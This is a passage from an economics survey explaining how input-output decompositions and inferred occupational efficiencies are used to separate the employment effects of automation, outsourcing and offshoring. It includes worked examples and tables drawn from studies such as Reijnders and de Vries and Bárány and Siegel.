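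Outsourcing in the two-industry economy illustrates the problem. Goods firms cut value added per unit of output from 0.8 to 0.7 and raise purchased services from 0.2 to 0.3. Total value added stays at 192 because it always equals final demand in an economy without foreign trade. The usual decomposition still attributes a loss of 12.1 to the lower value-added coefficient and a gain of 12.1 to the change in the inverse, although neither change could have happened without the other.

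Their remedy replaces the two overlapping factors with a fabrication effect and a mix effect. The fabrication effect comes from a change in value added per unit when all purchased inputs change in the same proportion to offset it. The mix effect comes from substituting one purchased input for another. In Dutch data for 33 industries between 1972 and 1986, at constant prices, the loss that the usual method attributed to lower value-added coefficients shrank to a tenth of its size. The contribution of purchased inputs changed sign, and that of final demand hardly moved.

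Dietzenbacher and Los expect the same problem when researchers decompose changes in jobs. The loss of 12.1 jobs to lower labour per unit under outsourcing is calculated for a goods industry that cuts a fifth of its workers and buys nothing in their place. Dietzenbacher and Los propose changing labour first while all other inputs adjust in proportion, then the balance between purchased inputs and capital, and finally the mix of purchased inputs. Averaging the possible orders, as before, gives these results for the goods industry if the price of goods stays at 1.00 and the owners of capital keep any saving.

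| Jobs gained or lost through | Automation | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Less labour, with other inputs rising in proportion | −9.3 | −8.7 |
| Shift between capital and purchased services | −2.7 | +4.1 |
| **Total** | **−12.0** | **−4.6** |

The remedy improves the account of outsourcing, because each step now describes a change that firms could make, but it worsens the account of automation. Machines replaced all of the labour in that case, but under the proportional rule extra services replace some of it and then have to be removed again. Dietzenbacher and Los treat the rule as a default, and suggest a different one where researchers know which input replaced another. That condition is hard to meet in studies of automation, because researchers are usually trying to find out which input replaced the workers.

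At first, few employment studies made this correction. Knez's *Decomposition of Supply, Demand, Trade and Value Chain Driven Determinants* extends it to employment in 43 countries, with separate fabrication effects for domestic and foreign suppliers.

### Comparing tables and projecting them forward

Leontief tested whether technique was stable by using an earlier year's coefficients to calculate how much each industry would have had to produce to meet a later year's final demand. The gap between calculated and actual output measures how much technique changed. In the two-industry economy after outsourcing, the old coefficients give 120 units of services, but actual output is 132.8. To do this for the United States, Leontief needed both years in the same prices, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics produced its first price indexes by industry for this purpose in 1953.

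Anne Carter's *Structural Change in the American Economy* (1970) extended such comparisons to the American tables for 1939, 1947 and 1958. She found that the labour needed to deliver a given set of final products had fallen much more than the total of purchased inputs, though the mix of those inputs had changed. Automation produces this pattern in the example, but any other way of making workers more productive would too.

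Economists also used the tables to forecast employment and demand. After the Second World War, when many people expected another depression, the Bureau used the 1939 coefficients, adjusted for expected changes in technology, to project employment in 1950. It found that demand for steel and other products would be strong. The forecast was roughly right and established the method's reputation in Washington. As Kohli points out, the forecast's accuracy also depended on the economists' assumptions about final demand and labour productivity.

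In 1982, Leontief argued in *Scientific American* that new kinds of mechanisation and computing were displacing workers, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Leontief and Duchin (1986) then tried to estimate the effect up to 2000 in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*.

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin changed the coefficients by hand. For each computer-based technology, such as robots, computer-controlled machine tools and office equipment, they estimated how much labour it would save and how quickly firms would adopt it. They assumed, for example, that word processors would save 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Together, these assumptions imply that offices would need 56% fewer typists for the same work. They then ran the model under separate scenarios with no further automation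 after 1980, slower adoption, faster adoption, and demand reduced until the expected workforce could meet it.

In this last version, the number of clerical workers fell by 1.4% between 1982 and 1995, while total employment grew by 34%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used much the same forecast of final demand but expected clerical jobs to grow by 26.5%. The disagreement was almost entirely about how much office labour would be needed per unit of output. The tables could not settle this because they only describe the past.

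Clerical employment grew, but by much less than the Bureau expected. The typing assumption was probably too strong. Leontief and Duchin had based it on the most optimistic of several estimates, and other studies they cited found savings of 20% to 50%. They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, but in practice people revise documents more often when revising is easy.

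Leontief and Duchin also assumed no technical progress except in computer-based equipment, so employment in occupations that made little use of computers grew with demand. Their projection showed farm jobs rising by 46%, although agriculture had needed fewer and fewer people over the previous century. The assumption isolates the effect of computers, but it makes the projected number of jobs in each occupation almost useless as a forecast.

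Leontief and Duchin were closer on total employment. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition to the new technologies, and American unemployment in 2000 was about 4%. Occupations changed less than their assumptions implied. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measured how much the occupational structure of American employment changed in each period since the late nineteenth century, and found that it was most stable from 1990 to 2017. Computers may have changed the work in many occupations without shrinking them, which a model with fixed tasks for each worker would not capture.

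McCurdy, in *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change*, built a related model for Canada that removed two of these weaknesses. In the comparison economy without microelectronics, productivity kept improving at the pace of the 1970s. McCurdy also let productivity gains raise incomes and therefore spending. In the model, over the nine years from 1981, microelectronics displaced 5% to 6% of the workforce required in 1990. McCurdy then calculated how much more the economy could produce once those people had new jobs. Because McCurdy assumed that the displaced workers would find jobs, the result measures the scale of the adjustment needed and is not evidence that it would happen.

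### Old tables and broad industries

The Bureau needed a staff of 50 to 75 people to compile the input-output table for 1947. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, complained that Leontief and Duchin had to rely on tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977 to study a technology that was spreading in the 1980s. Avelino and colleagues report that statistical offices long published tables only every three to five years, often with changed industry definitions. Several databases now offer consistent annual series, which help with studies of the past but are of little use for studying a technology that has been in use for only a year or two.

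Ayres and colleagues also noted that each column describes the average technique of a whole industry, so a few highly automated factories hardly change it. The effect of a new technology on the national figures can therefore be smaller than the errors in the coefficients.

Broad industries can also make automation look like outsourcing. Suppose goods firms rent their new machines from a leasing company instead of owning them. The rent is a purchase of services, so the services coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.28 while labour per unit of goods falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A researcher who used the average of 0.5 workers per unit of services would estimate that about six of the twelve lost jobs return in the service industry, but the leasing company may need very few workers.

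## What have input-output studies found about technology and jobs?

A national input-output table can show work moving from goods firms to service firms within the country, but it does not cover the workers who take over when work moves abroad. This is a problem because offshoring, the transfer of stages of production to other countries, can change domestic employment in the same way as automation.

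In the two-industry economy, suppose that goods firms outsource the same work as before, but to service firms abroad. For each unit they make, they cut their own labour from 0.5 to 0.4 and import 0.1 units of services. They still buy 0.2 units from domestic service firms, so both industries still make 120 units. Goods firms employ 48 people and service firms 60, or 108 in total, the same as under automation.

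A 2016 column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, calls technological change and offshoring "observationally equivalent" in their effect on domestic labour demand. It summarises work by Laurie Reijnders and colleagues at the University of Groningen, who count all the workers who contribute to a product, wherever they live. The worldwide count falls when machines replace workers, whereas most of the jobs lost to offshoring reappear in another country.

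If foreign firms use the same recipes as domestic ones, each unit of services requires 0.625 jobs, so the 12 imported units require 7.5 jobs abroad. The last two rows of the table divide the domestic loss between the fall in worldwide labour and the fall in the home country's share of it.

| | Automation | Offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost at home | 12 | 12 |
| Jobs gained abroad | 0 | 7.5 |
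| Domestic loss attributed to technology | 12 | 4.4 |
| Domestic loss attributed to relocation | 0 | 7.6 |

The method separates out the effect of technology well but imperfectly. Offshoring involves no new technology, yet the method attributes 4.4 of the lost jobs to technology because, as with domestic outsourcing, the purchased services use capital as well as labour.

### Following the whole supply chain

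In *Technology, Offshoring and the Rise of Non-Routine Jobs*, Reijnders and de Vries (2017) applied this approach to 40 countries between 1999 and 2007. They combined a world input-output table with labour force survey and census data, sorted into 35 industries and 11 occupations. They counted production and clerical workers as routine and the other nine occupations, from drivers to managers, as non-routine. The non-routine share of employment rose everywhere except Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia.

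They define a supply chain by the country and industry that complete a product. With a "rest of the world" added to the 40 countries, there are 41 × 35 = 1,435 chains. The Leontief inverse of the world table gives the output that each chain requires from every industry in every country, and the occupational data convert that output into workers. For each occupation, country and chain:

jobs = (1 / country TFP) × labour per dollar of output × country's share of the work × chain's share of world spending × world income

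Labour per dollar of output covers the whole supply chain. Reijnders and de Vries measure it in efficiency units, which are workers adjusted for their country's TFP, with one American worker in 1999 equal to one unit. They use changes in this term to measure supply-chain technology. They estimate each term's effect by changing the terms one at a time, year by year, and averaging the results from two different orders.

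The production chain for cars completed in Germany provided 3.4 million jobs worldwide in 1999 and 4.0 million in 2007.

| | Country TFP | Chain technology | Location | Demand shifts | World income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers, worldwide | −193 | −216 | +189 | +52 | +371 | +204 |
| Production workers, Germany | −47 | −91 | −141 | +17 | +155 | −108 |
| Production workers, China | −43 | −18 | +116 | +7 | +32 | +95 |
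| Support service workers, worldwide | −42 | +28 | +17 | +11 | +72 | +85 |
| All workers, Germany | −128 | −100 | −239 | +51 | +422 | +7 |
| All workers, worldwide | −460 | −224 | +303 | +132 | +926 | +677 |

German production workers lost 141,000 jobs to relocation and 138,000 to technological change, with the two technology terms combined. The location column doesn't add up to zero because much of the work moved to countries with lower TFP, where the same task takes more workers.

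Reijnders and de Vries plotted the efficiency units that each chain used per $100 of output in 2007 against the number in 1999, for all chains. A slope of 1 would mean no general change. The slopes were 0.85 for production work and 0.86 for clerical work, so chains tended to need about 15% less of each. For non-routine work, they were 1.01 for manual jobs, such as driving and support services, and 0.96 for professional, managerial and sales jobs. Individual chains varied widely around these lines.

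Input-output studies have found that technology raised the share of non-routine jobs far more than relocation did. In the United States, technological change within production chains accounts for an increase of 2.7 percentage points and relocation for 0.25.

These figures describe the mix of jobs. Relocation barely changed that mix, but it still removed 4.9 million American jobs, compared with 6.2 million for chain technology. The mix barely changed because relocation removed 2.2 million routine jobs and 2.7 million non-routine ones, while nearly all of the jobs lost to chain technology were routine.

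The results for other rich countries suggest why. For chains completed in advanced countries, the share of work done in emerging countries rose with a slope of 1.30 for production work and 1.24 for professional, managerial and sales work, so offshoring by this measure extended well beyond production work.

### The productivity residual inside the method

Chain technology is supposed to come directly from input-output tables and counts of workers, but calculating it also requires an estimate of each country's TFP. Reijnders and de Vries take these estimates from the Penn World Table, an international database, so any error in them affects their results.

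Italy's measured TFP fell over the period. The decomposition attributes 1.1 million additional jobs to this fall, because producing the same output takes more workers when productivity is lower. The fall may reflect idle capacity or mismeasured output rather than worse technology.

In the United States, the TFP term removed 12.6 million jobs, twice as many as chain technology, but the comparison of 2.7 points with 0.25 leaves it out. This omission does little harm to the conclusion about routine work, because a country's TFP applies equally to all its occupations. For the same reason, an error in TFP hardly affects the balance between routine and non-routine jobs in that country, but it can change how much of a job loss is attributed to chain technology and how much to national productivity. Reijnders and de Vries tried two other TFP series, and their main conclusions held.

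Using a single TFP figure for each country creates a further problem when work crosses borders. Suppose a task done by 100 German workers moves to a country with half of Germany's TFP. If it takes 200 workers there, the method counts them as 100 German workers and correctly records relocation with no change in technology. But if the new factory is as modern as the old one and needs only 120 workers, the method counts them as 60 and wrongly records that technology saved 40% of the labour. Reijnders and de Vries acknowledge that a multinational might take its home productivity with it, but industry data cannot show when this happens.

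Cheap labour can cause the opposite error. Because wages are low, the new factory might use fewer machines and 300 workers. The method would count them as 150 workers and treat the factory's technology as using more labour. The method rules this out by assuming that each task uses labour and capital in fixed proportions, and each product uses tasks in fixed proportions. Firms then never respond to prices, as in Leontief's own model.

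Work by Reijnders and her colleagues, summarised by RIETI, relaxes the second assumption. They studied 291 manufacturing chains completed in 21 advanced countries between 1995 and 2007. The share of costs paid to workers without a college degree fell in 280 of them, by 8.2 percentage points on average. The share paid to college graduates rose by 4.4 points and the share paid to capital by 3.8. They estimated how firms respond to the relative prices of labour and capital, and found that prices explained only a minor part of these changes. This gives some support to the simpler method, at least in manufacturing.

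### How much goes to trade

That work nevertheless gives trade a bigger role. In a simulation, technology that favours college graduates and capital reduced demand for workers without degrees by about as much as the reorganisation of chains did. The results differ partly because the narrower sample covers manufacturing, which is more exposed to offshoring, and partly because the simulation measures jobs instead of the mix of jobs. When Reijnders and de Vries restricted their analysis to manufacturing chains, relocation and technology both had bigger effects, but technology still had the larger effect on the mix of jobs.

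*Labour Market Inequalities* (Los, De Vries and Ye, 2023), a report for the European research project GI-NI, extended the method to 2000–2014. It grouped occupations into four business functions: fabrication, research and development, management, and marketing. In France, Spain and Italy, trade removed considerably more fabrication jobs than technology did. In Germany and the United States, trade and technology removed about the same number.

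But "trade" is a wider category here. It combines the relocation of intermediate stages with changes in where firms complete products and in what consumers buy. Reijnders and de Vries count most of those changes separately, as demand shifts. The table regroups their estimates for routine jobs to match this wider category and compares them with the GI-NI estimates for fabrication jobs. All figures are percentages of employment in the first year.

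| | Technology, routine jobs, 1999–2007 | Relocation only, routine jobs, 1999–2007 | Relocation and demand shifts, routine jobs, 1999–2007 | Technology, fabrication jobs, 2000–2014 | Trade, fabrication jobs, 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −15.1 | −0.9 | −15.0 | −20.2 | −23.2 |
| France | −18.5 | −8.1 | −13.0 | −18.8 | −32.2 |
| Italy | −7.8 | −7.4 | −18.4 | +6.8 | −47.8 |
| Spain | −6.9 | −6.1 | −0.1 | −25.3 | −37.2 |
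| United States | −19.5 | −4.0 | −8.9 | −21.8 | −24.0 |
| Poland | −23.5 | +4.7 | +10.3 | −47.5 | +3.3 |

For Germany, changing the definition alone raises the estimated effect of trade from almost nothing to the same size as that of technology. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement, because in the earlier US data technology still accounts for twice as many lost routine jobs as trade. The two studies also cover different jobs and years, since fabrication excludes clerical work and the second period includes the financial crisis.

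The wider definition probably exaggerates trade. The "consumption" effect in the GI-NI report adds between 32% and 40% to fabrication employment in all eleven countries shown, from Germany to China, which suggests that it mostly reflects growth in world spending. If German spending on haircuts grew 10% while world spending grew 35%, the method would add 35% to German hairdressing employment, then subtract about 25 points because German hairdressers' share of world spending had fallen. It would count that subtraction as trade, even though haircuts are not imported. For the same reason, Spain's large trade effect may partly reflect the collapse of its building industry after 2008.

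Some of the technology effects also look doubtful, such as the estimate that technology removed half of Spain's management jobs. The occupational classification changed during the period, and the newer version counts many small shopkeepers as sales workers instead of managers, so some of these jobs may have been reclassified rather than lost.

In Eastern Europe, trade slightly increased fabrication employment, while technology reduced it by more than 40%, partly because these countries were catching up with richer ones. Technology removed 105% of China's initial fabrication jobs, which is possible because the yearly losses include jobs that growing demand had added since 2000. Los and colleagues say their exercise accounts for changes in employment but does not explain them. It treats technology and trade as independent, although better communications may both automate clerical work and make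 it easier to move abroad.

### Skill mix in Britain

Hoskins (2000) used similar accounting in *The effects of sectoral and technological changes on the skill composition* to estimate how far technology and shifts in employment between industries changed the skill mix of the British workforce in each decade from 1951 to 1991. The estimates cover six skill groups, separately for men and women. Hoskins measured the composition of employment, so the results show which kinds of worker gained or lost share, not whether technology reduced the number of jobs.

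The split also depends on how finely the data divide the economy. Suppose that 80% of textile workers and 40% of pharmaceutical workers are unskilled, and that the two industries start with equal workforces. If the pharmaceutical workforce grows to three times the size of the textile workforce, the unskilled share of the two combined falls from 60% to 50%. A researcher with data on each industry would attribute the whole fall to the shift between them, but in data on manufacturing as a whole it would look like technical change within one industry. Hoskins (2002), in *Aggregation, technological change and the skill structure of the British Economy 1951-1991*, examined how such grouping affects the estimates for the same four decades.

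Hötte and colleagues group both papers with Reijnders and de Vries and four other studies of technology and skills. All seven provide "suggestive evidence" that technology lowers the relative demand for unskilled or routine work. But a fall in relative demand is weak evidence that technology has replaced workers. As Hötte and colleagues point out, a new industry that employs mostly skilled people lowers the unskilled share even if no machine replaces anyone.

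*Jobs for the Skilled* (Gregory, Zissimos and Greenhalgh, 2001) used input-output data to study employment in Britain between 1979 and 1990. It counted the skills needed to make both the intermediate products and the capital goods that each industry bought, so it included the people who build the machines, whom most input-output studies leave out. Technology saved labour and growth in domestic demand created jobs, and both favoured skilled workers. Trade had only small effects. Services created more high-skilled jobs than low-skilled ones.

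### Productivity gains along the chain

These decompositions take final demand as given, so they leave out the extra sales that follow when technology makes a product cheaper. In a 2016 paper, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr studied how such effects spread between American industries. Their model holds spending shares constant, so a 2% fall in the price of goods raises purchases by about 2%.

In the neutral case of the two-industry economy, goods firms would then sell 2% more units while using 2% less of each input per unit, so they would buy about as many services as before. As customers, service firms would pay less for goods, so they could cut their own prices and sell more. The effects of a productivity gain therefore pass from suppliers to customers, whereas those of a fall in demand pass from customers to suppliers, because a goods firm that loses sales to imports buys fewer services.

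Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr tested a model of how changes in supply and demand spread between industries. They used two supply changes, in industry TFP and foreign patents, and two demand changes, in Chinese imports and federal spending. The results broadly matched the model, and the effects through other industries were larger than those in the industry where the change began. The direction in which the effects spread agrees with Autor and Salomons's finding that employment in an industry rises when its suppliers become more productive but hardly changes when its customers do.

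In *Technological interdependencies and employment changes in European industries*, Cresti, Dosi and Fagiolo (2022) measured the research and development (R&D) spending embodied in the inputs that each industry buys. Across 29 industries in 14 European countries between 2008 and 2014, those that relied more on other industries' R&D had lower employment.

Higher TFP at a supplier makes its product cheaper, which helps customers expand. Research at a supplier may produce a better component or machine that lets customers manage with fewer workers, whatever its price. Timing may matter too, since demand in much of Europe was weak from 2008 to 2014 and lower costs may have brought few extra sales. A researcher who measured only supplier TFP or only supplier research could reach the wrong conclusion about supplier technology in general.

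### Recent studies of digital technology and demand

The most recent work adds specific technologies to the supply-chain method. Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, split employment growth between 2012 and 2019 into the parts due to changes in labour per unit of value added, links between industries, and final demand. They compared each part with exposure to nine families of technology, including 3D printing, e-commerce and computer vision. They measured exposure by matching the text of patents to descriptions of industries and multiplying the result by each country's earlier investment in computer equipment per worker.

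Across manufacturing and services together, none of the nine technology families had a statistically significant relationship with total employment, though some did with its components. For example, industries more exposed to e-commerce technology needed less labour per unit of value added, but the net change in employment was too small to distinguish from zero. Exposure to computer vision was associated with less labour per unit of value added in manufacturing, and with more jobs that depend on foreign buyers in services.

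These results are correlations. Nine technologies, eight outcomes and three groups of industries give 216 estimates, of which about 11 would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the technologies mattered. Some results are also hard to explain, such as the negative link between computer vision and final demand, as Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge.

The study's general finding that productivity removes jobs while demand adds them also needs careful interpretation, because the study measures value added in current prices. Inflation alone therefore looks like jobs lost to productivity and regained through demand. Comparing industries within a country removes general inflation from the regressions, but not from the totals for each industry.

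In *Measurement and Empirics of Structural Change in an Input-Output Framework*, Wirkierman proposes to test how far growth in final demand made up for the jobs that rising labour productivity removed between 1995 and 2022. The proposal uses the 2025 release of the OECD's input-output tables, measures final output in constant prices, and follows Pasinetti in grouping together all the labour behind each final product.

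Reijnders and de Vries estimate that in the United States between 1999 and 2007, national TFP and chain technology together removed 18.7 million jobs, while growth in world income added 36.8 million. But this offset is partly arithmetic. If output per worker rises and employment doesn't fall, the accounts must show demand making up the difference, whatever caused demand to grow. In the two-industry economy, the twelve jobs lost to automation might return because cheaper goods led people to spend more, or because the government hired the same firms to build hospitals. A decomposition would show the same gain from final demand in both cases, although only the first is a real income effect of the technology.

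## How is the efficiency of an occupation inferred?

Economists who study occupational efficiency infer it from wages and the mix of occupations that firms hire. They assume that firms choose the cheapest mix that will do the job, and use a model to work out how much effective work an hour in each occupation must yield. Reijnders and de Vries instead count how many workers of each kind a supply chain needs.

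Bárány and Siegel (2020), in *Biased Technological Change and Employment Reallocation*, inferred the efficiency of occupations in the United States from 1960 to 2017, using census data. They sorted industries into goods (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing), low-skilled services (such as shops, transport and restaurants) and high-skilled services (such as finance, health, education and government). They sorted jobs into manual occupations (such as cleaning, care and food service), routine occupations (such as factory, building, clerical and sales work) and abstract occupations (managers, professionals and technicians).

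Over those 57 years the routine share of employment fell by 26 percentage points and the abstract share rose by 23. The goods sector's share fell by 25 points, almost all of it in routine jobs. Because the two shifts overlap, a model in which technology differs only between sectors can reproduce much of the change in occupations, and one in which it differs only between occupations can reproduce much of the change in sectors. Bárány and Siegel therefore gave each of the nine combinations of sector and occupation its own efficiency.

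### From pay to efficiency

Each sector's output depends on the hours worked in the three occupations:

Y = [(α_m L_m)^((η−1)/η) + (α_r L_r)^((η−1)/η) + (α_a L_a)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1))

The L terms are manual, routine and abstract labour. The α terms are their efficiencies, which have the same role as A^L in the first section. The elasticity of substitution between occupations is η, and capital does not appear.

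Under the competitive hiring that Solow also assumed, the ratio of two occupations' wages equals the ratio of what their last hours produce. For routine workers and any other occupation, o, this gives:

L_r/L_o = (w_o/w_r)^η × (α_r/α_o)^(η−1)

Multiplying both sides by w_r/w_o turns the ratio of workers into a ratio of pay. With θ for an occupation's share of the sector's wage bill:

θ_r/θ_o = [(α_r/α_o) / (w_r/w_o)]^(η−1)

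The term in square brackets is how much effective work a dollar buys from routine workers compared with the other occupation. Solving for the efficiencies gives the formula:

α_r/α_o = (θ_r/θ_o)^(1/(η−1)) × (w_r/w_o)

Relative efficiency is the relative pay share, raised to the power 1/(η−1), times the relative wage. The census provides the pay shares and the wages. Bárány and Siegel adjust the wages for experience, sex, race and country of birth, so that a change in who works in an occupation is not mistaken for a change in its wage.

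The formula compares occupations within one sector. To compare sectors, Bárány and Siegel use the prices of what they sell, because in a competitive market prices fall faster in sectors where costs fall faster. Growth in GDP per worker then sets the overall level. For each census year, the model uses nine data points (six pay ratios, two relative prices and one growth rate) to solve for nine efficiencies, so it fits exactly and no data are left to test it.

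### A cut in routine jobs, read as a gain in efficiency

In the two-industry economy, automation reduces the goods industry's routine workforce from 40 to 28 and leaves the other 20 workers in place. Wages do not change, so routine workers' total pay falls from 2 times that of the others to 1.4 times, or 70% of the old ratio. If η is 0.6, the exponent 1/(η−1) is −2.5, and the relative efficiency of routine workers rises by a factor of 0.7^(−2.5), or 2.44.

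None of these workers got better at their jobs. Machines took over part of their work, but the production function does not include machines, so the calculation attributes all the routine work to the 28 people who remain. Bárány and Siegel intend this, since their model represents technology that replaces routine workers as a rise in routine efficiency.

The factor is 2.44 rather than 40/28, or 1.43, because firms use more routine work when higher output per hour makes it cheaper. With η at 0.6, a 2.44-fold gain leads them to use 71% more effective routine work per other worker, which offsets much of the reduction in workers needed. A gain of only 1.43 would have cut the routine workforce by less than 30%. The right figure would be 1.43 if firms used occupations in fixed proportions, as they actually do in the example economy.

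As η rises towards one, firms respond more strongly to efficiency gains, so the formula implies ever larger gains for the same fall in jobs. When η is exactly one, firms' extra use of an occupation offsets the labour saved by any gain, so pay shares never change and no value of α can explain the data. When η is above one, occupations are substitutes and more efficient routine workers would receive a larger share of the wage bill, so a fall in their share implies that they became less efficient.

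The table applies the formula to the example and to Bárány and Siegel's figures for the American goods sector. In that sector, routine workers' total pay fell from 3.9 times that of abstract workers in 1960 to 1.25 times in 2017, and their relative wage fell by 17%.

| Elasticity between occupations (η) | Example: relative efficiency of routine workers multiplies by | US goods sector, routine relative to abstract, 1960–2017: multiplies by |
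|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2.44 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 3.28 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 5.95 | 259 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Outsourcing has the same effect on inferred efficiency as automation. Goods firms again employ routine workers and others in a ratio of 1.4 (28.6 to 20.4), so the inferred relative efficiency of routine workers again rises 2.44-fold, although no technology has changed. The neutral improvement reduces both groups by the same proportion, so their relative efficiency does not change. Occupational efficiency therefore distinguishes automation from neutral progress, which TFP cannot do, but it does not distinguish automation from outsourcing, which TFP does.

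The formula also leaves out how much money the technology saved. TFP growth ranged from 0.1% to about 8% for the three machines that replaced the same 12 workers at different costs, but the formula gives a factor of 2.44 for all three because it does not include the cost of the machine.

Changes in wages are less of a problem, provided that η is right. Suppose the displaced workers compete for jobs and routine wages in the goods industry fall by 10%, with the workforce still at 28. Firms would be expected to hire more routine workers at the lower wage. Because they did not, the formula gives a larger gain of 2.86.

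Market power, which distorts both TFP and labour's share, also matters less. If goods firms raised their price to 1.25, the split of the wage bill between routine and other workers would not change. Bárány and Siegel (2019), in *Engines of Sectoral Labor Productivity Growth*, note that such comparisons require only that firms minimise their costs, even if they charge more than those costs. Market power can still distort the comparisons between sectors in the 2020 version, because those rely on prices.

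### Which elasticity?

As with capital and labour, researchers cannot estimate both the elasticity and the efficiencies from pay and employment data over time unless they restrict how efficiency may change. Bárány and Siegel wanted to avoid such a restriction, so they set the elasticity at 0.6, based on other studies.

The studies Bárány and Siegel cite in 2020 use elasticities of substitution between occupations from 0.53 to 0.81. Only Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, estimate the elasticity. They find values of 0.53, 0.66 and 0.8 for 21 occupations, depending on the method and the countries included. The others choose a value that makes a larger model fit. Georg Duernecker and Berthold Herrendorf use 0.56 for two occupations, Lee and Shin (2019), in *Horizontal and Vertical Polarization*, use 0.70 for ten, and Aum, Lee and Shin (2018), in *Computerizing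 industries and routinizing jobs*, use 0.81, also for ten. Bárány and Siegel argue that broader groups should be harder to substitute for one another, since a firm can swap a typist for a filing clerk more easily than a clerk for a manager. This supports a value near the bottom of the range for three groups, but doesn't favour 0.6 over 0.5.

The inferred efficiency gain varies greatly across this range of elasticities. In the American goods sector, an elasticity of 0.53 implies that routine workers became about 10 times more efficient relative to abstract workers between 1960 and 2017, or 4% a year. An elasticity of 0.81 implies about 350 times, or nearly 11% a year. The 2019 paper also gives a different figure, 0.9, for the estimate by Goos and colleagues. At 0.9, the 30% cut in the example would imply a 35-fold gain.

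The estimated size of an occupation's efficiency growth means little without the elasticity of substitution between occupations used to calculate it. The direction is more reliable, because every elasticity in the literature is below one, and for any such value a falling pay share combined with a small change in wages implies rising relative efficiency. Reversing this result would take good evidence that broad occupations are substitutes, with an elasticity above one, and no study in this literature has offered any.

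### Occupation or sector?

Having inferred the nine efficiencies for each census year, Bárány and Siegel split their growth into parts:

growth of α = neutral part + sector part + occupation part + remainder

The neutral part of efficiency growth is common to all nine combinations of sector and occupation, the sector part to all workers in a sector, and the occupation part to all workers in an occupation. The remainder is specific to one combination, such as abstract workers in goods. The growth of each efficiency was then predicted from some of these parts alone, and the distance between the predicted and inferred values was measured. A distance of 0 is a perfect fit, and a distance near 1 means that the prediction does little better than assuming the same growth everywhere.

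| Parts used in the prediction | 3 sectors, 3 occupations | 12 industries, 3 occupations | 12 industries, 10 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral part only | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
| Neutral and sector | 0.906 | 0.782 | 0.914 |
| Neutral and occupation | 0.168 | 0.555 | 0.616 |
| All three parts | 0.106 | 0.302 | 0.445 |

With three sectors and three occupations, a worker's occupation alone accounts for most of the growth in efficiency, and the sector alone for almost none. With finer categories, occupation is still the best single predictor, but a much weaker one. Most of this drop comes from splitting the three sectors into twelve industries while keeping the same three occupations, so the efficiency of routine work evidently changed at quite different rates in, say, mining and retail.

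Some of the loss is mechanical, as Bárány and Siegel point out. The three parts use five free numbers per period to fit nine combinations, but only 21 to fit 120. If efficiency growth were pure noise, the all-parts distance would be roughly 0.45 with nine combinations and 0.83 with 120. The actual distances are well below these, so there is a real pattern at each level of detail, but the 0.106 for the broadest categories makes that pattern look stronger than it is.

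They also put each set of predicted efficiencies into a model of the whole economy, in which people choose occupations and households choose what to buy. With the occupation part, the model missed the actual 1960–2017 changes in occupations' employment by 5% on average and changes in their relative wages by 6%. With the sector part, it missed both by 69%. With neutral progress alone, it missed them by about 65%, so neutral progress still produced about a third of the shift. Neutral progress can move people out of routine jobs without replacing anyone because households in the model spend more of their income on services as they grow richer, and services employ fewer routine workers.

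In this model everyone works in some occupation, so total employment is fixed. It can explain which jobs people moved to, but it cannot show that technology reduced the number of jobs.

The importance of occupations holds up fairly well when the elasticity, η, changes. Bárány and Siegel (2018), in an earlier version of *Biased Technological Change and Employment Reallocation* covering 1960–2010, repeated the split for values of η from 0.1 to 1.9, leaving out 1. The occupation part was always the largest, explaining between 49% and 82% of the variation in efficiency growth. But this test measures only how much of the variation follows occupational lines, not its direction. The occupation part implies that routine workers became more efficient when η is 0.5, but less efficient when it is 1.5.

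Adding capital weakens the result more. Bárány and Siegel's 2019 paper includes two kinds: computers and software, which can easily substitute for routine workers, and all other capital, which combines with labour as a whole. With capital included, the sector part fits better than the occupation part, with a distance of 0.227 against 0.408. The ranking also depends on the elasticity of substitution between occupations.

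| Elasticity between occupations | Distance, neutral and sector | Distance, neutral and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.455 |
| 0.6 | 0.227 | 0.408 |
| 0.7 | 0.359 | 0.339 |
| 0.8 | 0.587 | 0.247 |
| 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.167 |

The order reverses when η is about 0.7, in the middle of the published range. This happens because the exponent 1/(η−1) magnifies changes in pay shares, and routine workers' pay share fell in all three sectors. The closer η is to one, the more this shared fall outweighs everything else in the formula.

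The two papers therefore reach different policy conclusions. The 2020 paper suggests helping workers to change occupation rather than supporting particular industries. The 2019 paper suggests that policies aimed at an occupation within a particular sector might be more suitable than either.

They agree about routine work. In the 2019 paper, the efficiency of routine work grew faster than that of any other occupation in every sector, by 5.59% a year in goods, 2.92% in low-skilled services and 1.32% in high-skilled services. Without that growth, output per worker in the whole economy would have risen about 30% more slowly between 1960 and 1990 and hardly at all from 1990 to 2017. In goods, routine efficiency growth rose from 3.7% a year in the first period to 7.8% in the second. Some of that acceleration is probably due to trade, because outsourcing raises this measure as much as automation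 does, and a good deal of American factory work moved abroad in the second period.

### When technology goes backwards

Some of the inferred efficiencies fall over time. In the 2019 paper, the efficiency of abstract workers in high-skilled services falls by 2.4% a year. This implies that an hour of work by a doctor, teacher or banker yielded about a quarter as much in 2017 as in 1960, which is hard to believe.

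When η is below one, the formula implies that an occupation whose pay share rises is losing efficiency relative to the others, unless its wage rises enough to account for the increase. In high-skilled services, abstract workers' share of pay rose from 48% to 73%. Bárány and Siegel find falling efficiency mainly in combinations of sector and occupation like this one, where employment was growing.

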